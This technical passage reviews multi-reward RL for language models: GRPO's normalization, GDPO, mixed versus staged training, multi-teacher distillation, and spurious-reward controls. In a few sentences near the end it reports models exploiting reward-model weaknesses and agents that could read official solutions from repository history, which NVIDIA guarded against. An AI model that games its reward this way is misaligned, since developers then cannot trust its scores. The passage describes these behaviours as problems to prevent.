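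Suppose the reward is accuracy, which is 1 or 0, plus a language score between 0 and 1, as in DeepSeek-R1. The model writes four correct answers to a question, with language scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, so the total rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9. Subtracting the mean of 1.95 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two right and two wrong answers with equal language scores would get the same advantages. Training therefore pushes down a correct answer with 10% of its words in the wrong language as hard as it would push down a wrong answer in the second case.

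Lowering the language weight doesn't help. At a tenth of the weight, the totals are 1.1, 1.1, 1.09 and 1.09, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. If every answer has the same accuracy $a$, the language score is $\ell_i$ and its weight is $w$, then

$$A_i = \frac{(a + w\ell_i) - (a + w\bar{\ell})}{w \cdot \mathrm{std}(\ell)} = \frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}$$

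The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so any positive value gives the same result. (Software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only if the weight is minuscule.)

Larger groups can make the effect stronger. Suppose all 16 answers in one of DeepSeek's groups are correct, 15 are entirely in the right language, and one has a single stray word among 500. Under the printed formulas, that answer's advantage is −3.87, the same as for one wrong answer grouped with 15 right ones. This might be one reason the language reward kept language consistency stable in DeepSeek's 7B ablation. It also suggests how a reward for tidiness could compete with one for accuracy. DeepSeek hasn't published the within-group scores that would show how often this happened.

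The weight does matter when accuracy varies. Take four answers with accuracy 1, 1, 0 and 0 and language scores 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0. GRPO gives them advantages of about +0.90, +1.09, −1.09 and −0.90, which depend mostly on correctness. Language accounts for about 1% of the variance in total reward in this group, compared with all of it in the group where every answer was correct, although its weight was 1 in both.

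A reward's effective weight, or how much one point of that reward changes the advantage, can differ from its stated weight, the coefficient in the formula. Under GRPO, the effective weight is the stated weight divided by the standard deviation of the group's total reward. For the language reward, it is 20 in the first group and about 2 in the second. Reducing the stated weight to 0.1 leaves the effective weight at 20 in the first group and lowers it to 0.2 in the second.

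### How often accuracy ties

The cancellation affects only groups in which every answer has the same accuracy, so its importance depends on how common they are. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate this for training with a single right-or-wrong reward. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, they are all right or all wrong with probability

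$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

They applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which Llama 3.1 8B's success rate is known from 64 attempts at each. With 8 answers per problem, 44% of groups would tie, and with 16 answers 32% would. The model solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, so larger groups can't produce a mix of right and wrong answers on them.

With only an accuracy reward, groups whose answers all get the same score contribute nothing to training, and Bay and Yearick call them silent. Their analysis leaves out blended rewards but extends to them easily. If a second reward differs between the answers, it alone determines the group's update. For example, when every answer is wrong and the second reward is for using the right language, the group trains the model to use that language but not to answer correctly.

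Bay and Yearick also prove a formula for the strength of an update. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, GRPO's update for a prompt is the difference between the average directions that favor right and wrong answers, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. An evenly split group has the largest multiplier, 0.5. The same result holds for any reward that takes two values, because GRPO's normalization removes the effect of the size of the gap between them. The group of four correct answers with language scores of 1.0 and 0.9 is evenly split, so it gets the maximum multiplier.

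The proportion of tied groups also rises during training. In a simulation with 6,000 problems, in which a single parameter controlled the chance of solving each one, the proportion climbed toward 100% as more problems became easy. If real training follows the same pattern, a language or format reward determines more of the updates as the model improves, even if its stated weight never changes. Filtering can reduce this effect, and some recipes, such as DAPO, discard groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. A filter based on accuracy also removes the language signal in those groups, but one based on total reward, such as Olmo 3's, which skips groups with identical rewards, would keep a group with slightly different language scores.

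### Normalizing each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a different order of operations. (They work at NVIDIA and are not the team that tested reasoning judges.) Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, first normalizes each reward separately within the group, subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. It then multiplies each normalized reward by its weight and adds them:

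$$A_i = w_1 \frac{r_{1,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_1)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1)} + w_2 \frac{r_{2,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_2)}{\mathrm{std}(r_2)}$$

A final step normalizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The ratios between advantages stay the same.

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO discards useful distinctions between answers. When one of two answers earns no reward, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the other earns one reward or two. GDPO doubles the advantage when the other answer earns both. They add that GDPO also separates cases in which every answer has the same total, such as three answers with $r_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. At equal weights, the example doesn't show this, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and every advantage is zero, as under GRPO.

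The same kind of cancellation appears in the language example. The group has accuracy scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and language scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0. Normalizing gives +1, +1, −1 and −1 for accuracy and −1, +1, −1 and +1 for language. With equal weights, the sums before the final step are 0, +2, −2 and 0, so a correct answer with slight language mixing ties with a wrong answer that has none.

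The next table compares GRPO, GDPO and a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but skips the division. Group A has the four correct answers, and group B is the mixed set. The GDPO figures are from before the final step.

| Method | Language weight | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.90, +1.09, −1.09, −0.90 |
| GRPO | 0.1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.99, +1.01, −1.01, −0.99 |
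| GRPO without the division | 1 | +0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | +0.45, +0.55, −0.55, −0.45 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.1 | +0.005, +0.005, −0.005, −0.005 | +0.495, +0.505, −0.505, −0.495 |
| GDPO | 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, +2, −2, 0 |
| GDPO | 0.1 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | +0.9, +1.1, −1.1, −0.9 |

GDPO fixes the problem in group A, where lowering the language weight now reduces the language signal. But it creates a new problem in group B, where a difference of 0.1 in language counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. This happens because GDPO applies each weight to one standard deviation of the reward, which varies from prompt to prompt. With both weights at 1, the effective weight per point in group B is 20 for language and 2 for accuracy. To make GDPO treat group B roughly as GRPO does, a developer would have to set the language weight to 0.1.

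Only the version without the division keeps the stated weights. Olmo 3 uses that version, and Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 does too. The reward for that later DeepSeek model includes length penalties and a language-consistency term. Dropping the division removes the cancellation that R1's printed formulas imply.

### What the GDPO experiments found

The evidence on skipping the division is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call tools such as search or calculation functions. One reward scored the output format 0 or 1, and another scored the tool calls from −3 to 3. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four answers per prompt, and repeated each run five times. The table shows average results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

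| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The model trained without the division never learned the format. This may be because the tool-call score can vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1, so the larger reward dominates without normalization. GRPO's division amplifies the format reward whenever the tool-call scores tie. This effect caused trouble in the language example, but here it may have taught the model the format. If so, multiplying the format reward by 3 or 6 in the run without the division should restore much of the learning, which would be easy to test.

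GDPO made modest gains over ordinary GRPO in both accuracy and format. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 and 0.6 points respectively.

The mathematics experiments have two competing rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems. They compared GRPO and GDPO for each model on five benchmarks, making 15 comparisons. GDPO produced fewer answers over the limit in all 15. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is better supported for length than for accuracy.

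GDPO's largest accuracy gains over GRPO came on AIME 2024, which is also the noisiest test because it has only 30 problems. For the 1.5B model, GRPO lowered the score from 29.8 to 23.1, while GDPO kept it at 29.4. But GDPO scored below the untrained model on AIME in all three cases. The length reward reduced accuracy on hard problems under both methods, though by less under GDPO.

In a coding experiment with rewards for passing tests and for staying within the length limit, GDPO had higher pass rates than GRPO on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates became nearly equal, and GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers. GDPO's pass rate was 1.8 points lower on one set and 3.3 points lower on another than in the two-reward run. This may be because GDPO normalizes all rewards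 to the same size, so each added reward reduces the share of the signal that comes from passing tests.

### Changing the weights, or the reward

Liu and colleagues also tested whether stated weights control behavior. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained a 7B model with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under GRPO, reducing the length weight to 0.75 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by 0.4 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.5 changed the share by 0.2 points. Under GDPO, the changes were 1.3 and 0.6 points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

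GRPO's cancellation could explain part of this, but GDPO preserves the weights and its results still changed little. The more general explanation is that the length reward was easy to satisfy: in the training curves for the 1.5B model, it reached its maximum within about 100 steps. Once nearly every answer earns a reward, it barely varies within a group, so neither method gives it much influence at any weight. By then the model has already learned to satisfy it, and a lower weight only slows that learning.

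A second set of runs worked better. In these, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The results for the 7B model on AIME were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

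Only the last run ended with a higher score than the untrained model, and the gain was less than one problem out of 30. With the condition in place, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 also steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight became a usable way to control that share.

The same condition would break the tie in the language example. If wrong answers earn nothing for language, the language rewards in group B become 0.9, 1.0, 0 and 0. GDPO then gives about +1.89, +2.10, −2.00 and −2.00, so both correct answers score well above the wrong ones. The condition would not change group A, where every answer is correct, so GRPO would still penalize slight language mixing as heavily as an error. M-Thinker uses the opposite condition, in which a model earns nothing for correctness unless the language is right.

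A developer could instead lower an auxiliary weight during training, so that the model learns a format or language early and training can focus on accuracy later. Under GRPO, lowering the weight would have no effect in tied groups until it reached zero, and tied groups become more common as the model improves. It would have an effect in split groups, but the language reward in the example already had little influence there.

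Under GDPO a schedule would work at first, but the final normalization can undo it. Suppose that language scores vary in every group, accuracy varies in a fraction $f$ of them, and the two are unrelated. The batch's variance is then $f + w^2$, so in a group with tied accuracy, an answer one standard deviation above average in language gets an advantage of

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{f + w^2}}$$

If half the groups have mixed accuracy and the language weight is 1, the advantage is 0.82. Lowering the weight to 0.1 reduces it to 0.14. But if the model then masters enough problems that only one group in ten has mixed accuracy, the advantage at the lower weight rises to 0.30, and at one in a hundred it reaches 0.71. That is only about an eighth below 0.82, despite the tenfold cut in weight. Without either division, the same cut would reduce the language signal tenfold at any stage of training.

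## One mixed run, successive stages or separate specialists

GDPO and similar methods balance several rewards on the same answer, but rewards on different prompts can interfere too. Training that improves one skill can weaken another, which Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the "see-saw" effect. To limit the damage, developers train all the skills at once, train them in succession, or train a specialist model for each skill and merge the specialists into one.

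### One run over every skill

NVIDIA trained its earlier models in separate reinforcement learning stages for different tasks, but trained the Nemotron 3 family on all tasks at once. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, training on them together was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall, while the staged approach often made some skills worse.

The paper's evidence is a set of benchmark scores from one run of Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model. All of the scores rise steadily, which counts against severe interference among the measured skills. But the paper includes no staged run of the same model, so the scores can't establish that mixed training beats staged training. The paper also doesn't report how often each kind of run exploited its rewards, which would be needed to support the claim about reward hacking. Nano's pipeline also kept preference training as a separate,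 later stage.

### Successive stages

*Nemotron 3 Super* describes a pipeline with both a mixed run and separate stages. The mixed run covers 21 environments (sets of tasks with their own scorers) and 37 datasets. NVIDIA reports that training on all of them gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. NVIDIA gives no scores for the regressions.

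Each step of the mixed run uses 256 prompts, so an even split would give each environment about 12. Some skills need even fewer. NVIDIA converted 2% of the prompts, and later 1% (about three per step), to a low-effort mode in which the reward depends on correctness and the number of tokens. Low-effort performance still improved on a wide set of benchmarks.

Next comes a software engineering stage, in which the model edits a code repository over many turns and earns a reward only if its patch passes the tests. NVIDIA separated this stage because these attempts take much longer to generate than answers to ordinary prompts and would hold up a mixed run. The final stage trains on preferences alone. NVIDIA says narrow training causes regressions, so both later stages carry that risk. The paper's description of reinforcement learning gives no scores between stages, so outsiders can't tell whether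 either one caused regressions.

Other developers also train in stages. The written summary of Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* lists three reinforcement learning stages for Z.ai's GLM-5, covering reasoning, then agentic tasks (those in which a model acts through tools over many turns), then general tasks. The summary comes from slides made with AI assistance, so it is a guide rather than a primary record. Z.ai also distills across stages, which *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) describes as a way to integrate or recover skills that degrade from one stage to the next. This suggests that Z.ai found, or at least expected, some damage from training in sequence.

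### How multi-teacher distillation works

For MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, Xiaomi starts with one SFT model and uses reinforcement learning to train specialists from it in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety, each with its own rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which each expert learns from example answers in its own domain and is then trained with GRPO using reward models for that domain. Both developers merge the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

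Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out the merging step in detail:

1. The trainer draws a prompt from a mixture of domains in fixed proportions.
2. The student writes a complete answer.
3. The trainer sends the answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain.
4. The teacher reads the answer without writing one of its own, and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.
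5. The trainer compares those probabilities with the student's and updates the student.

The advantage of the token $y_t$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the student, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.25 and the teacher would have given it 0.5, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher would have given it 0.025, the advantage is −2.30. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. Ma and colleagues limit the advantage to between −5 and 5.

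Averaged over the student's own choices, this advantage is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher. The objective is the usual one for reinforcement learning, with the reward removed and the specialist replacing the reference model. RLVR rewards or penalizes every token according to the final result, while this form of MOPD gives each token its own signal and uses no program to check the answer. A student that makes the same mistake as its teacher, with the same probability, gets no correction. A correct solution can still get negative advantages wherever the teacher would have proceeded differently.

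Xiaomi's default formula for MiMo-V2-Flash adds a reward term, $\alpha \hat A_{\text{ORM}}$, where $\hat A_{\text{ORM}}$ is the advantage from an outcome reward such as a correctness check and $\alpha$ is a coefficient. Raising $\alpha$ has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient, since both let the student move further from the teacher to earn reward. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the later MiMo-V2.5 uses the same term to keep any single teacher from limiting the student's ability. By contrast, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with the distillation loss alone. Recipes called MOPD can therefore differ in whether verifiers still train the student directly.

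The coefficient $\alpha$ also has to account for the different scales of the two signals. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the KL divergence between student and teacher started at about 0.04 per token, which would mean a typical advantage of about 0.3 in size if the gaps between them were small and evenly spread. GRPO's advantages are usually around 1 in size, and the same value applies to every token in an answer. With $\alpha = 1$, the outcome reward would therefore outweigh the teacher's signal on most tokens.

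Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. The formula above uses only the token the student wrote, but the teacher assigns a probability to every possible token at that position. Solar Open 2 learns from all of these probabilities. So does DeepSeek-V4, which used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Ma and colleagues found that using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens gave slightly worse results than using the student's token alone. NVIDIA tried matching the wider distribution for Nemotron 3 Ultra and got lower scores on some agentic benchmarks. These results come from different models and teachers, and NVIDIA presents its own as preliminary.

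### A controlled comparison

Ma and colleagues, nearly all at Xiaomi, compared the three arrangements on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Every method started from the same SFT model and covered mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement over the SFT model each method reproduced, so 0% matches the SFT model and 100% matches the specialist. The imitation row is ordinary supervised finetuning on the specialists' answers.

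| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed run | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Successive stages | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Imitation of the specialists | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

The staged model learned instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering. Its mathematics score fell during the software engineering stage, which is direct evidence of interference. But instruction following, the first skill trained, barely declined, so the loss doesn't depend only on how long ago a skill was trained. The experiment used only one order, and another might have led to smaller losses.

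MOPD's lead over the mixed run looks larger in these percentages than in the underlying scores. Its accuracy was higher by 0.2 percentage points on mathematics, 1.1 on instruction following and 1.6 on software engineering, where the gap amounts to 8 problems out of 500. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison supports choosing a mixed run over stages more strongly than it supports choosing MOPD over a mixed run.

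Ma and colleagues also describe MOPD as more sample-efficient, because the student matched its teachers on two of the domains after 25,000 to 30,000 answers in each, while the mixed run needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. This comparison leaves out the specialists' own training, which took about 150,000 to 175,000 answers each. With that included, MOPD used slightly more training than the mixed run.

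A second round raised MOPD's average from 94% to 99%. The team trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the merged model, then merged again. No one tested whether a longer mixed run would have gained as much.

### What the student doesn't inherit

Results from larger models vary more between skills. The table gives scores before and after MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA merged Ultra's specialists in two rounds, and the last column shows the scores after the second. BrowseComp tests web research, Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions, and Terminal Bench tests work on a command line.

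| Model | Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | The student itself | 86.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
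| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |

Xiaomi claims that MOPD preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance "across all domains", but its own BrowseComp and creative writing scores contradict this. The creative writing result is more informative because no specialist beat the starting model there, so the merge had no improvement to transfer, yet the score fell by 3.9 points. Distillation avoids putting different rewards into one run, but it still changes shared parameters, so the see-saw effect can return. Xiaomi also trained a safety specialist, but its comparison of student and teachers includes no safety benchmark.

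NVIDIA attributes the small gain on Humanity's Last Exam to the fact that the teacher can only score what the student generates. Ultra's reasoning teacher was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student had never seen. If a problem needs a method that never appears in the student's attempts, the teacher can give those attempts low scores but can't supply the method. Distillation works best when the student already produces good steps some of the time and the teacher assigns them a higher probability than the student does.

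NVIDIA partly solved this problem with a warm-up, a short round of supervised finetuning on data from the teachers' own training. On BrowseComp, Ultra scored 44.4 with the warm-up followed by MOPD and 33.0 with MOPD alone, which was only 2 points above its starting score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up added 0.4 points. The comparison doesn't include a warm-up without distillation, so some of the BrowseComp gain may have come directly from imitation.

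Ma and colleagues found that a stronger teacher can make the student worse. When they replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and better model, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6. With the version that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, it fell below 1%. The initial KL divergence was about five times that with the original specialist, so the new teacher assigned low probability to much of the student's output. MOPD therefore seems to need teachers trained from the same SFT model as the student, or a warm-up that brings the student closer to them.

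### Whether NVIDIA's claims conflict

In December 2025, NVIDIA said mixed training was better than separate stages. Six months later, it wrote that mixed training dilutes the signal, because each domain supplies only a few samples per batch as the number of environments grows. It added more than ten specialists for Ultra, but every recipe in the family still includes the mixed run.

| Model | Mixed run | Later reinforcement learning or distillation |
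|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Verifiable tasks | Preference training |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Verifiable tasks and a generative reward model | Software engineering, then preference training |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Verifiable tasks | More than ten specialists, merged in two rounds |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Verifiable tasks and preference rewards | Specialists, merged in two stages |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Verifiable tasks | None |

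The earlier claim compares a mixed run with successive stages, while the later one compares a mixed run with the same run followed by specialists, so both could be true. The results of Ma and colleagues fit both, since the mixed run beat the staged one and MOPD beat the mixed run. But those results come from a smaller model with three domains, and NVIDIA hasn't published an equivalent test of either claim. Ultra's scores show that the specialists and the merge improved on the mixed checkpoint, but not whether a longer mixed run that used the same additional computation would have achieved less.

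Whether narrow training damages other skills, as NVIDIA claims, also depends on the case. Xiaomi trained a coding agent on about 120,000 environments and reports that the model improved on other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. After reinforcement learning on mostly non-scientific subjects, one of Ultra's specialists improved on scientific ones too. These results don't contradict the regressions that NVIDIA saw with Super, because those runs differed in size and task variety, but they suggest that a developer can't predict the damage from the number of environments alone.

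No one has tested the claim that mixed training is less prone to reward hacking, though Ettinger and colleagues suggested much the same about Olmo 3. NVIDIA took steps against reward hacking when it trained Ultra's specialists. It had observed that larger models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model during preference training, and it built a larger reward model for the chat specialist. For the software engineering specialist, it deleted later commits from each repository so that the agent couldn't read the official solution. Training specialists separately makes such flaws easier to fix, because a developer can retrain one without changing the others. But the student may learn an unnoticed exploit from its teacher during the merge, and a merge without an outcome reward has no verifier that could catch it.

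According to Interconnects, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 in one joint run over coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, with no mention of MOPD. Microsoft finetuned MAI-Thinking-1 on the reasoning traces of three specialists, then gave it a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek similarly finetuned V3.2 on the outputs of six specialists and then trained it in one mixed GRPO run, but moved to MOPD for V4. The imitation result in the comparison by Ma and colleagues isn't a fair test of the MAI-Thinking-1 and V3.2 recipes, because it lacks the final reinforcement learning run that could correct what imitation missed.

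The choice also depends on how a developer organizes its staff. Lambert argues that Ai2 kept the Olmo recipe simple partly because it couldn't coordinate as many parallel projects as a large company. Ma and colleagues list organizational advantages of specialists, such as letting each team choose its own rewards and restart a failed run without stopping the others. Developers would therefore have reason to adopt MOPD even if the resulting models were only equally good, so its spread is weak evidence that it produces better ones.

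### Prompt shares as reward weights

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports the exact share of prompts for each source of training signal in the merge, which recipes with one mixed run often leave out. NVIDIA ran 120 steps of mixed reinforcement learning, trained specialists, and distilled them into the 120-step model in two stages. During distillation, benchmark scores improved at different rates, and some peaked within a few steps and then declined. NVIDIA therefore weighted the first stage toward domains that improve quickly and tend to regress, and the second toward slower ones.

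The shares below are NVIDIA's. The last column combines them, using 512 prompts per step for 30 steps in the first stage and 1,024 prompts per step for 40 steps in the second.

| Teacher | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 35% | None | 9.5% |
| Reasoning | 25% | None | 6.8% |
| Alignment, trained mainly on preferences | 20% | 30% | 27.3% |
| Vision tool use | 15% | 20% | 18.6% |
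| Vision reasoning | None | 20% | 14.5% |
| Video | None | 20% | 14.5% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% | 8.6% |

NVIDIA doesn't identify the benchmarks that declined, but it reports that chat and vision improved more slowly than agentic tasks and reasoning. It retired the agentic and reasoning teachers after the first stage, so the early peaks were probably in those two areas. The prompts for those areas then went to the frozen copy, which gives no signal while the student matches it and pulls the student back once it drifts. On those prompts, the training objective is a KL penalty with no reward.

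In the second stage, NVIDIA also softened the teachers by replacing each with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. The advantage then can't fall below about −0.22, even when the teacher gives a token almost no probability. A token twice as likely under the teacher as under the student gets +0.18 instead of +0.69. The mixture shrinks both positive and negative advantages but bounds only the negative ones, which keeps a few tokens with very low teacher probability from dominating the updates.

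The shares act like the coefficients in a reward formula, as in any blend spread over different prompts. But a share alone doesn't determine a teacher's influence, for two reasons.

One is answer length. NVIDIA's printed update adds up the signal from every token in an answer, while Ma and colleagues divide by the answer's length. Suppose reasoning answers average 20,000 tokens and chat answers 1,000. With the first stage's shares of 25% and 20%, the reasoning teacher would then score 25 times as many tokens as the alignment teacher. If the training software divides by answer length, the reasoning teacher would have only 1.25 times the alignment teacher's weight. The shares can't be treated as weights without knowing which version NVIDIA ran.

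The other is the remaining gap between student and teacher. As the student approaches a teacher, the advantages shrink and that teacher's influence fades, even if its share stays the same. Under GRPO, by contrast, a small auxiliary reward can gain influence as the model improves. A fading signal is easier to control, but it doesn't prevent the declines that NVIDIA saw, because the other teachers keep changing the shared parameters. NVIDIA reports no merge run with different shares, so outsiders can't tell how much the final balance of skills depends on the shares.

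The shares also don't show what each teacher learned to prefer, and the teachers had auxiliary rewards of their own. The video teacher's correct answers lost up to 5% of their reward as reasoning grew from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. If the model failed to put its reasoning between the proper tags, NVIDIA set the answer's task reward to zero and its advantage to −5, below the −3.87 minimum that the standard GRPO formula allows with 16 answers. The vision tool-use teacher lost reward for duplicate or malformed tool calls. The alignment teacher's training included a small penalty for long reasoning, prompts aimed at language mixing, and rewards for abstaining when uncertain.

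None of these terms appears in the formula that trained the student. A reader would need the teachers' recipes to know to check whether the student cuts its reasoning short or declines to answer more often. The recipes still don't show how strongly each teacher learned a habit, or whether the student applies it outside that teacher's prompts. Running the alignment teacher and the student on the same questions would help answer this, but NVIDIA's list of released checkpoints includes the base and final models and none of the teachers.

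## Testing whether the reward caused the change

Researchers can test whether a reward caused a gain in score by repeating the training stage with a reward that carries no useful information. If the score still rises, the content of the original reward did not cause the whole gain. Outsiders can run this control only if they can download the starting checkpoint, and the result is easiest to interpret when they also know what the model saw in pretraining.

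### Coin flips as a reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran such controls on ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. They trained each model with GRPO on the same mathematics problems and changed only the rule that scored each answer 1 or 0. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba specialized for mathematics. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from MATH.

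| Reward | Answers that earn 1 | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match an answer marked as wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, picked by chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the box for the final answer | +13.8 |

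On AIME 2024, the random reward raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of all ten models. The other rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The results also depended on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. For the Llama models, spurious rewards mostly had no effect or lowered the score.

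### The habit behind the gain

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions. It could not run the code, so it made up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%, although the reward did not depend on whether a solution used code.

This shift could account for about half of the 21.4-point gain. If the model had written code for every problem and kept the 60.9% accuracy it had when using code, its score would have risen by 11.5 points. The estimate is rough because the model may have been using code mainly on problems that suited it.

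Shao and colleagues then induced the habit without any training, by starting every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points, more than two thirds of the gain from the random reward. With the same sentence, Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4 points and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 21.6, since code did not help those models.

In the run that rewarded correct answers, by contrast, the share of solutions with code rose at first and then fell, while the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The two runs' final scores differ by less than 8 points, but the change in the solutions suggests that only the correct-answer reward taught the model much that was new.

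Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers, including this one, against official and standardized evaluations, and found that most had significantly underreported the models' scores before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did under a proper evaluation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores lower when the evaluation wraps each question in a chat template. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could raise the model's initial score considerably. Training with the random reward may therefore have partly taught the model to handle the test's format.

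### Why a random reward changes a model at all

With random rewards, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, which is zero. One might expect the updates to cancel out. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in June 2025, but their February 2026 revision attributes the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model. For each token, GRPO maximizes

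$$\min\big(qA,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $q$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and chance makes the advantage +1 or −1 equally often. Once a token has become more than 20% likelier, a positive advantage stops pushing it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Once it has become more than 20% less likely, only the upward push remains. A token that started with a probability above 83% can't become 20% likelier, so clipping can only push it up. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model was already very likely to write.

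Experimental support for this explanation is mixed. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, the runs did not reproduce the gain within 650 steps. With other random seeds, however, performance in unclipped runs rose or fell by chance.

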